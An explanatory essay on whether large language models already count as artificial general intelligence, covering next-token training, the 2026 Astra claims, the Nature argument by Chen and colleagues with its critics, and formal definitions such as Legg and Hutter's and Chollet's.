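# Testing the claim that a text predictor is already artificial general intelligence

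## What a text predictor is and what the dispute is about

A large language model is a program that takes in text and calculates how probable each possible next piece of text is. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for a machine whose abilities are about as broad as a person's. Some researchers and company leaders say that large language models already are AGI. Others say that a program built to predict text can only imitate AGI. The two sides often disagree even when they accept the same test scores.

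A text predictor is a program trained to give probabilities for the next piece of a text. The phrase is ambiguous because it can refer to the program's training, its output or its internal workings. A general reasoner is a system that can solve unfamiliar problems across many fields, however it was trained. By these definitions, one system can be both. Whether any existing system is both is a factual question, but arguments about AGI often get stuck on what to call the system before they address it.

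### Tokens, prediction and the training loss

The pieces of text are called tokens. A common word is usually one token, while the software splits a rare word into several. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a university textbook, gives the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer.", which a widely used method splits into seven tokens: "Lei", "den", "is", "beautiful", "in", "summer" and the full stop. Developers settled on a compromise between whole words and single letters because a model that used only whole words could not handle any word missing from its vocabulary, and single letters would make every text very long.

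In training, the model receives the beginning of a text and gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The text itself supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. The training program then computes a loss, a number that is high when the prediction was bad. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

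loss = −ln p(actual next token)

Suppose a model receives "Leiden is beautiful in" and gives three candidates the probabilities below, with the remaining 0.29 spread over the rest of its vocabulary.

| Candidate next word | Probability | Loss if this word comes next |
|---|---|---|
| summer | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| spring | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| traffic | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The next word in the sentence is "summer", so the loss is 0.69. If the model had given "summer" a probability of 1, the loss would have been zero. The training program calculates how each of the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, affected the loss, and shifts each one slightly so that "summer" would get a higher probability next time. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. A loss can also be expressed as a number of equally likely options. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a choice between two tokens, and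 an average loss of 2 corresponds to a choice among about seven, according to *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025).

The losses on successive tokens add up to the loss on the whole text. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, it gives the sequence a probability of 0.01, and the three losses sum to 4.61, which is the loss for a probability of 0.01. So although the model produces one token at a time, training it to reduce the loss on each token makes whole passages of the training text more probable.

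To generate text, the software uses the model's list of probabilities to pick a token (either the most likely one or a random draw weighted by probability), adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model continues from real text during training but from its own output in use, so later predictions are based on text that includes any earlier mistakes.

This kind of prediction can do more than finish sentences. A lecture at Vassar College (2025) uses the prompt 'The sentiment of the sentence "I like Jackie Chan" is', followed by a blank. Comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" for the blank turns the text predictor into a classifier of opinions, without training it for that task. The same method works for translation and answering questions.

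### What developers add to the predictor

Pretraining, the long first stage of training, produces a base model. A base model may respond to a question with a list of further questions, because such lists are common in the training text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages of training, describes a base model as "knowledge without behavior". The assistants that people use in 2026 have had a good deal of further training.

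Instruction training usually comes first. Developers continue the same next-token training, but on curated dialogues in which an assistant answers a user's requests well. The amount of text is small. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) gives an example of about 0.6 billion tokens, against 4 trillion in pretraining, or roughly one for every 6,700 pretraining tokens. That is enough to teach the model the form of a good answer, but hardly enough to add much new knowledge.

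Many developers then train the model using human ratings. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes this procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers and choose the ones they prefer, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. The language model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable, while keeping the changes small enough not to damage its command of language. Ratings are a better guide to what people like than to what is correct. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers often skip this stage for models meant for reasoning or work as agents.

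Mathematics and programming allow a stricter method. The model attempts a task that a program can check, for instance by running tests on the code, and training makes successful attempts more probable. The developers of the language model Mellum 2 finished its training this way. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every task in their collection had an unambiguous automatic check, so they did not need a reward model, whose errors could have misled the training. This method does not reward resemblance to human writing, so an odd solution that passes the check counts as much as a textbook one.

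It is less clear how much reinforcement learning can add. *What Broke & Why* calls it "a sculptor, not a source", and describes a model whose search queries were all malformed before it had instruction training. With no successes to reinforce, the reward stayed flat. The case shows that the method needs some successes to start from, but not how far a model can get once it has them.

All these stages change the same weights. For this reason, Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* against picturing a neutral predictor with a removable layer of manners on top. After the later stages, the model still outputs probabilities for the next token, but they no longer simply estimate what a human author would have written. Describing such a model as "trained to predict text" is accurate but omits these later stages.

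Current models also write out reasoning before they answer, often where the user can't see it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 experts, illustrates this with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately gave "sugar cube" and a long explanation of why it fitted. A model that first wrote out its reasoning went through a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, then answered "coffee bean". The model still generates each word of the reasoning by predicting the next token, but its final answer now depends on these intermediate steps as well as on the question.

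The last addition is the harness, the software outside the model that controls what text it receives, what information is kept and which tools it may use. A suitable harness turns the model into an agent. It sends some of the model's output to a search engine or a computer's command line as an instruction, returns the result as new text, and repeats the cycle until the task ends. Tools can change results a great deal. Lin cites GeneGPT, a system that connected an OpenAI model to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a benchmark of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems.) The comparison involved several different models, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the tools. Still, anyone who says that "the model" can or cannot do something needs to say whether that includes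 the harness.

### AGI as a contested label

The term "artificial general intelligence" goes back at least to 1997, when Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper about future arms races. Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge and can replace people in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations. They did not have to be conscious. A few years later, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that this title was too controversial, and that the AI researcher Shane Legg proposed "Artificial General Intelligence" after an email went round to friends. None of them, he says, knew of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel dates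 the proposal to "2002 or so". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates it to 2001 and the book to 2007. An AGI in the book's sense has some understanding and control of itself, and can learn to solve problems that it did not know about when it was created. A system could meet Gubrud's definition and fail this one, and people have added many more definitions since. Goertzel concedes that the term is weak, since no real system is good at everything and nobody is quite clear what intelligence is.

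### What the system can do, and what to call it

Whether a language model is AGI depends on what it can do and on what the term "AGI" requires. A claim about capability specifies a system, a kind of task, the conditions and a success rate. For example, one such claim is that a particular agent, with specified tools and no human help, repairs four out of five faults in programs of a given size. Measurement can show whether that claim is true, but it cannot show whether the system is AGI until the people in the dispute agree on what the term requires.

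Suppose two programmers, Ruth and Piet, have worked with the same AI agent for three months. Ruth says it is AGI because it has handled every kind of desk work the office gave it. Piet says it isn't, because each morning it has lost whatever it learned the day before unless someone wrote it down. They agree about what the agent does and how much help it needs, so another month of results would not bring them closer. They disagree about what "AGI" means. Ruth thinks breadth of work is enough, while Piet thinks an AGI has to keep what it learns. If Piet had instead predicted that the agent would fail on a programming language invented last week, they could have tested his prediction.

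Real disputes about AGI often mix disagreement over the term with disagreement over what a system can do. In September 2026 OpenAI released its model Astra and said that AGI might have arrived or be close. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reported how differently three researchers apply the term. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks that AGI came with the first large language models. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, doesn't apply the term because he thinks a truly intelligent system would need far less text and computing power. Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it only does faster what Goertzel could do alone, and that it lacks a creative spark. Bach's objection is about how much a system needs in order to learn, and Agüera y Arcas could accept all of it and still call the models AGI. Goertzel's objection is harder to classify. It would become a claim about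 capability once someone named a task that requires a creative spark.

Lin would drop the question of what these systems "really" are and ask which tasks they can reliably perform. That is sound advice for judging capability. But Lin also counts "already AGI" among the errors that mistake good performance for agency, experience or human-like understanding, and only some of the people who say it make that mistake. Gubrud's AGI did not need consciousness, so a speaker who uses the word in that sense is talking only about the work a system can do. Not everyone can ignore the label, either. According to Musser, it has steered trillions of dollars of investment, and a listener who hears "AGI" may well assume abilities that nobody has tested.

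A claim is falsifiable if some possible result would count against it. This standard has to apply equally to "it is AGI" and "it is not really intelligent." Either claim is unfalsifiable if the person making it can't name such a result, and can become falsifiable once they do.

Either kind of claim is best checked in a fixed order. Testers first write out the claim and the argument for it, then establish which definition of AGI the speaker means, because anyone can fit a definition to existing results. Next, they work out what "it only predicts text" would rule out if it were true. They then choose a test on which the two sides predict different results. It should use problems the system has not met, and the testers need to set the conditions and the human comparison with care. Evidence from inside the model can help where scores leave several explanations open. The testers then consider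 whether many separate scores add up to generality, and check for replies that no result could refute. Finally, they restate the claim without the label "AGI", as capabilities that somebody else can check.

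## Write out the claim and its argument

To be testable, a claim that a system is AGI must specify four things: the system, including its model, version and harness; a definition of AGI; a test that would show whether the system fits that definition; and a threshold for passing the test.

Suppose a company announces that its agent "can do any office job". The full claim might be that version 3 of the agent, with a web browser and no human help, is AGI, meaning that it does clerical work at least as well as an average clerk. The evidence would be that it finished 90 of 100 tasks taken at random from six firms, while the average clerk finished 85. A reader who rejects that definition of AGI can still check whether the tasks were typical and whether anyone helped the agent.

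Speakers usually leave some of this out. Sometimes their other statements supply it. If they don't, it is better to leave the space blank, because critics and admirers can each pick a definition that makes the claim absurd or true, as they prefer.

### What Brockman and Huang said about Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that AGI's arrival "might be about this model" and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. NDTV, crediting The Verge, quotes a stronger statement from Brockman: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

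Most of Brockman's other remarks are more cautious than that. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he called it "not unreasonable to feel" that the AGI era had begun, which describes what people may reasonably feel. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had consequences under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. He called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report from The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* (Business Standard) points out that OpenAI's launch materials do not say that Astra is AGI. The claim is therefore Brockman's own and not the company's.

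It is unclear even which system the claim refers to. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman said that the model to cross "most people's AGI threshold" might be the previous one, Astra or the next. The interview also contains the closest thing to a definition of AGI. Brockman said the real question is whether a system works as you would expect of "a real AI", one that can learn from you and adapt to your needs, and that it is a detail whether the system stores what it learns in its weights or in written notes. But "a real AI" needs a definition as much as "AGI" does. Earlier in the interview, Brockman praised the mathematician Alan Turing for replacing the vague question of whether a machine is intelligent with a test in 1950, but Brockman proposed no such test for AGI.

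Jensen Huang is chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the processors that OpenAI used to train Astra. A few days after the launch, he posted a message that The Tribune reprinted in *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*. He wrote that OpenAI had used more than 100,000 processors and had gone from ChatGPT to Astra in four years, and that "AGI has arrived". Astra's abilities can't be inferred directly from the number of processors used to train it. Huang had already said in March 2026 that AGI had been achieved, according to Tom's Hardware in *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. If he was right then, Astra did not bring AGI in September, unless he meant something different by the term.

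People who deny that Astra is AGI need to provide the same four things. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, provided most of them in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities, and he expects people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

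| Speaker | System | Definition | Test | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman | Astra, or the model before or after it | None; "a real AI" that learns and adapts comes closest | None; Brockman's main example is operating a computer | "Most people's", with no figure |
| Huang | Astra | None | None | None |
| Walsh (against) | Astra | A match for all human cognitive abilities | Trivial tasks that an eight-year-old can do | Any such task that Astra fails refutes the claim |

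Walsh's denial is easier to check than either of the claims he is responding to. It is also easy to evade, since few people who say that AGI is here mean that it matches every human ability. In the same article, Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argues instead that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra by, and therefore does not believe that Astra has achieved it. That is a good reason to withhold judgement, but it undermines the claim that Astra is not AGI as much as the claim that it is.

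The definition in OpenAI's charter could make Brockman's claim more precise. It describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard splits this definition into two conditions, breadth across kinds of work and enough autonomy to do the work without constant direction, and presents Astra's results on office and computer tasks alongside them. Those tasks are candidate tests, but the threshold is still unclear, because "most" could mean most occupations, most hours or most wages. Brockman also did not say he meant the charter's definition.

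The AGI Society, a research organisation with its own conference and journal, examined both men's statements a week after the launch in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The society also compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed, and noted that none is generally accepted. Some of these tests do set a threshold. For example, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality.

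The society also warned against crediting one system with the work of another. Within days of Brockman's remarks, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. A stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. The result is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but using it to show that Astra is AGI would credit Astra with a proof that another model found. The society marks such cases in its own comparison. Astra's entry for Turing's test, for example, reads "Prior GPT evidence" because the results came from earlier models.

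### A fuller argument, in five premises

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a comment article in Nature, is a better source because it gives reasons for the claim. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, conclude that current large language models are AGI by reasonable standards.

Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had reached a similar conclusion in 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compares language models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although its successors far outdid it. They held that language models were already general in five ways: the topics they cover, the tasks they perform, the kinds of data they handle, the languages they use, and their ability to take on a new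 task from instructions or a few examples. They gave most weight to the last, because it lets a model do things its designers never planned. Marcus answered at once in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023).

The 2023 argument asked for competence across many tasks and freely admitted that the models made simple arithmetic mistakes. Chen and colleagues also ask for expert performance. Their argument can be set out in five premises:

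1. Individual humans have general intelligence.
2. We infer this from how people behave, talk and solve problems, and we should judge machines in the same way.
3. General intelligence takes enough breadth and depth of ability. It does not take perfection, mastery of every task, likeness to humans or superintelligence.
4. Current language models have that breadth and depth, since they meet the first two of three tiers of evidence.
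5. General intelligence is the best explanation of this performance.

If all five hold, current language models have general intelligence. Only the fourth is plainly empirical. The first and third mostly define terms, the second is a rule about evidence, and the fifth can be read as different kinds of claim.

### Humans as the standard

Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence, and they think Turing would have too. They set aside the view that there is no such thing, even in humans, as too remote from most discussion of AI. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran objects in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* at Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers. Turing had an exact idea of a universal computing machine, which can do whatever any other computing machine can do once it has a description of that machine, but Easwaran doubts that Turing would have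 applied the same idea to intelligence.

In Erika Johnson's account of the article for the University of California, Chen states the conclusion as a conditional: insofar as individual humans have general intelligence, current language models have it too. Someone who thinks that nobody has general intelligence can agree with this, so the argument depends less than it seems to on the premise that individual humans have it. The premise matters more because it sets the standard at one person rather than humanity as a whole. Humanity can design suspension bridges and write sonnets in Finnish, but very few people can do both, and nobody calls the rest unintelligent.

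### Inferring intelligence from behaviour

Chen and colleagues write that we judge other people by what they say and do, and do not "peer inside their heads to verify understanding". No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates, and Chen and colleagues want the same rule for machines. Their description of how people judge each other is hard to dispute, but no experiment alone will settle whether the rule should apply to machines.

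The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing at Daily Nous, thinks it should not carry over unchanged. His first argument is an old one. A machine that looked up its replies in a table listing a sensible reply to every possible typed conversation could pass any test by keyboard, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table could never exist, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of only 100 tokens, while the visible universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin grants this but replies that the point is conceptual: if an unintelligent system can in principle produce the right behaviour, then intelligence does not consist in behaviour.

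That refutes anyone who defines intelligence as behaviour. It is a weaker objection to people who use behaviour as evidence of intelligence, since they can reply that no real machine answers by looking things up in a table of that size. Maudlin adds that language models show how small an unintelligent system with good outputs can be, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

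Maudlin's other argument is harder to answer. When we judge a person, we already know a great deal, above all that a human brain produced the answers. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that someone has been stocking the shelves with imitations. Similarly, people who know that engineers trained a system on a vast quantity of human writing have reason to ask it for more evidence than they would ask of a stranger. Maudlin doesn't consider this prejudice against machines, because a good inference uses everything that is known. His argument justifies more demanding tests, but it doesn't show that every test must fail.

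Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus published a short reply in Nature and a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that similar behaviour can come from different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could then sort pictures they had never seen. Nobody concludes that pigeons can reason flexibly beyond that task. They also cite a study in which language models and humans rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but where the evidence was thin or mixed, the humans often lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to give confident verdicts even when the material contained explicit signs of uncertainty.

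The news study is good evidence that matching answers can hide a difference in how they were reached. But the researchers found that difference by observing behaviour, including confidence and reasons as well as the final rating. So the study supports observing more of the behaviour instead of only scoring answers, which Chen and colleagues could accept. A critic who argues from "the processes differ" to "this is not general intelligence" must also assume that general intelligence requires processes like ours, which is a choice of definition.

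### Breadth and depth without perfection

Chen and colleagues use "breadth" to mean ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and "depth" to mean strong performance within those domains. They do not require a general intelligence to be free of error or able to do everything, because no human is. For example, no human can control eight arms independently, as an octopus can. They also do not require it to have a humanlike design or surpass human intelligence.

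Much of the argument rests on this definition, because it rules out several familiar objections before anyone looks at a model. If general intelligence is compatible with error, a model can invent facts and still have it, just as people can have false memories. If it doesn't require motor skill, a model doesn't need a body. The paper's example is the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. According to the paper, slow learning doesn't matter either, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a year. Elisa Freschi replies at Daily Nous that the gap between a child's experience of language and a model's training data is so enormous that it points to a different way of learning, not just a slower one. She may well be right, but this definition, unlike Joscha Bach's, doesn't include how a system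 learns, so the difference wouldn't count against general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues are less convincing about goals. They accept that language models do not set themselves independent goals, but answer that intelligence does not require this, because an oracle that replied accurately whenever asked would still be intelligent. Will Conner, another commenter, finds this answer far too hasty. It is at least plausible that a generally intelligent system must form new goals when its situation changes and pursue them flexibly. The oracle example shows that many people would call such a system intelligent, but not that they would call it generally intelligent, which is the property at issue.

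Daniel Story thinks the article's definition shifts. The article starts from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. When critics say that some of those tasks involve moving about in the world, the article accuses them of a bias towards humans. But a definition in terms of human tasks already has that bias. The article's defenders could reply that moving a limb is not a cognitive task, or that "almost all" leaves room for exceptions. Either reply would work, but a reader who writes out the claim should note which one it relies on.

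Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue more broadly that people now say AGI has arrived because they have weakened the term. In their view, it originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They regard definitions based on economically useful work as a later dilution.

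The history only partly supports them. AGI as Gubrud described it in 1997 could already replace people at work, so the economic reading is as old as the phrase. But in Goertzel and Pennachin's book, AGI had to learn to solve unforeseen problems. Chen and colleagues do not make that a separate requirement, so their definition is less demanding in this respect. A weaker definition makes a claim less interesting, but neither point decides whether models have the abilities in question.

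The philosopher Edward Feser objects that the argument gives no account of what intelligence is. It uses breadth and depth to set how much ability is enough, but doesn't explain what the ability is a sign of. Chen and colleagues reply to this kind of worry that we can recognise clear cases without an exact boundary, since we can tell that humans have general intelligence and that a pocket calculator lacks it, however well it calculates. That is true, and the method works for most things. Language models are harder to classify this way because they resemble humans in the range of what they can do and calculators in being manufactured. The two clear cases cannot show which resemblance matters.

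### The three tiers of evidence

The empirical part of the argument uses three tiers of increasing difficulty. The first, named after Turing's test, requires basic literacy and the ability to hold an adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at international olympiads, solutions to doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues say that the leading models have met the first two tiers and that the third is not a fair requirement, since hardly any human meets it.

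Quattrociocchi and colleagues object to the empirical premise, arguing that benchmark success is poor evidence of general ability. Developers can train a model on the benchmark itself or on very similar synthetic material, and its score then overstates what it can do elsewhere. They cite research on medical benchmarks in which models stayed accurate when key inputs were missing, but became unstable after minor changes to the questions. A model that can still name the disease without the scan must be getting its answer from something else. New evidence can answer this objection.

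Some of their other evidence is weaker. They quote an economist's estimate that AI will raise overall productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent in ten years. That figure depends on how fast firms adopt the technology and how they reorganise around it, so it is at best an indirect measure of what a model can do. They also discount the solutions found in early 2026 to some of the mathematician Paul Erdős's many open problems, saying that these were mostly rapid recombinations of known techniques and that some of the problems were merely obscure. The Navier–Stokes problem is not obscure, so that second objection does not apply to OpenAI's proof, though this leaves open how much the proof relies on known techniques.

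The AGI Society's warning applies to this premise as well. "Current language models" refers to a group of systems, so a Turing-test result for one model and an olympiad medal for another do not show that any single model has reached both tiers. To complete the argument, someone would have to name one model and show that it has the whole range, including creative and practical reasoning, for which no comparable award exists.

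### General intelligence as the best explanation

The last step is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting whichever available explanation of the models' behaviour best fits all the evidence. In a letter to Nature, *AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), Alfredo Vannacci argues that we already have a better explanation than intelligence. Chen and colleagues treat a person and a model as two black boxes and compare their outputs. Vannacci replies that only the human mind is a black box, since nobody fully knows how it works, and that our concept of intelligence came from it. Engineers built the language model and know its operating principle, the statistical optimisation of token prediction. On Vannacci's view, that principle is enough to explain the model's behaviour without appealing to intelligence.

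Vannacci's asymmetry is real, but saying that a model predicts tokens explains less than it seems to. A model predicts tokens both when it proves a theorem and when it gets a proof wrong, so token prediction alone does not explain why it succeeded. Bergen, one of the four authors, says researchers still lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Calling a system a text predictor also does not rule out that it is a general reasoner, since it can be both.

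Vannacci allows that AGI is possible and says it would be established by cognitive behaviour that a system's known mechanism cannot fully explain. It is hard to see how any machine could meet that condition, since a computer's mechanism explains whatever it does, at least in principle. If the same condition applied to people, a complete science of the brain would take away our grounds for calling each other intelligent. Vannacci can exempt humans, since the concept began with them, but then no performance by a machine could meet the standard.

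There is also a difficulty on the other side, in what "general intelligence" means in the final premise. If it means only broad and deep ability, it cannot explain the models' performance, because it is another name for that performance. The conclusion then follows from the definition and the test results, without the final premise. Anyone who accepts that definition should accept the conclusion if the results hold up, and Maudlin's and Vannacci's objections do not apply.

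Suppose instead that it means something inside the system that produces the ability and would carry over to new kinds of problems. Then the premise is a substantial claim about how the models work, and it is fair for Feser to demand an account of intelligence. One rival view is that a language model is a "stochastic parrot", which only recombines patterns from its training data. In Erika Johnson's account, this view implies that models must fail on truly new problems. If a model kept solving such problems, that would be evidence for a general capacity and against the parrot view, whereas success only on problems covered by its training data would favour the parrot view.

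## Fix which definition of AGI is meant

Brockman and Huang never said what they meant by AGI, so anyone checking their claims has to choose a definition, and the choice can decide the answer. Musser points out that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential abilities. Some definitions measure success across all possible environments, while others measure efficiency of learning, performance compared with people's, or paid work. Some researchers instead score a system on a fixed list of abilities, and others compare it with clear cases of intelligence.

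### Success across environments

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turns that definition into a formula. An agent is anything that receives signals and chooses actions. An environment is whatever the agent interacts with, such as a game or a maze. The environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number that is higher the better the agent is doing. In one example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one head. A better agent would also keep count of the results and change its guess if the coins turned out to be biased.

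The formula adds up the agent's expected rewards over every environment μ in a set E:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
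- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Since there are infinitely many environments, they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the rule that the simplest explanation fitting the evidence is the best. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated formula produces the same four numbers and then 58.

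This weighting heavily penalises specialists. Suppose a simple environment takes 10 bits to describe and chess takes 30. Their weights are then about one in a thousand and one in a billion, so perfect chess adds almost nothing to the total, while earning half the available reward in the simple environment adds about 0.0005. Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a crude program that records which actions have earned rewards and tends to repeat them. They argue that if the rules of chess changed, the champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

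Nobody can calculate the total exactly, because K can't be calculated in general. To know that a program is the shortest one that produces a given output, you would have to know what every shorter program produces. Some of those programs run forever, and Turing proved that no general method can identify them all. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable" and say that building a practical test from it is not straightforward. Any real test has to use a finite sample of environments.

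The measure also ranks agents by intelligence without setting a threshold for AGI, so it can't rule out any system as AGI until someone chooses one. The human score would be an obvious choice, but Legg and Hutter don't know what it is. They suggest that it might not be very high compared with the scores of some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing the human senses.

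Its weights are also open to dispute. K depends slightly on the programming language, and a difference of ten bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weighting. Someone who wants to know whether a machine can run an office has little reason to give the most weight to the environments with the shortest descriptions.

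With language models, it isn't even obvious whether to score the finished model or the design and training procedure that produced it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, points out that the theoretical agent with the highest possible score is a learning algorithm. The fair comparison is therefore with the design and training procedure.

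### Efficiency of learning

The AI researcher François Chollet argues that skill at a known task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy it with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a chosen range of tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes:

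skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the test requires something that the practice did not. If the simplest way to succeed in practice also works in the test, the difficulty is zero and the task contributes nothing. Experience means new and relevant information, so repeating something already mastered doesn't count.

Suppose two learners start an unfamiliar card game with the same prior knowledge, 0.1 on Chollet's scale, and both reach a skill of 0.8 in a test with a difficulty of 0.5. The quick learner needed experience of 0.1 and scores 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.1) = 2. The slow learner needed 0.7 and scores 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.5. A test of skill alone would give them equal scores. A program that came with a winning strategy would play just as well but score almost nothing on Chollet's measure, because he also counts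 what the developers built in when calculating difficulty.

A system does badly by this definition if it needs much more relevant experience than a person to reach the same skill. Chollet requires the comparison to use tasks that both can learn and the same skill threshold for both. The full formula uses the lengths of shortest programs, so, like Legg and Hutter's, it cannot be computed. In practice, researchers use substitutes such as Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles.

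The formula is hard to apply to a language model's training data because it counts only information relevant to the task. Training on trillions of tokens doesn't by itself lower the score. To score a model on the card game, someone would have to work out how much of its training text helps with that game. Whether pretraining counts as prior knowledge or as experience makes little difference, since the formula adds the two together. Bach's similar objection that models read too much concerns the total amount of text, not only the relevant part.

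Chollet also separates the learning process from its product. He counts a procedure that trains networks to play games as an intelligent system, but a finished network that plays one game as only a skill. A language model is partly both, because training produced its weights but it can pick up a new task from instructions and examples. The formula doesn't settle Piet's complaint that an agent forgets overnight, because Chollet assumes for simplicity that the learner starts afresh on every task.

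Chollet offers this as a useful definition of intelligence, not the only valid one. He defines AGI as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve new problems that its makers did not prepare it for. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists this AGI definition among many. The definition doesn't specify how efficient the system must be.

### Performance and breadth

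*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) replaces the single threshold with a grid that classifies systems by how well they perform compared with people and whether they are narrow or general. The ratings depend on what a system can do, not how it does it. The last column below shows where the paper placed the general systems of 2023.

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow example | General systems in 2023 |
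|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | No AI system, by definition |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Bard |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | The grammar checker Grammarly | None |
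| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

"Emerging AGI" is a low bar that the chatbots of 2023 already met. Someone who calls a system "AGI" without giving its level therefore tells listeners very little about its ability. The speaker can cite the grid accurately and still mislead listeners who expect something as good as a skilled professional.

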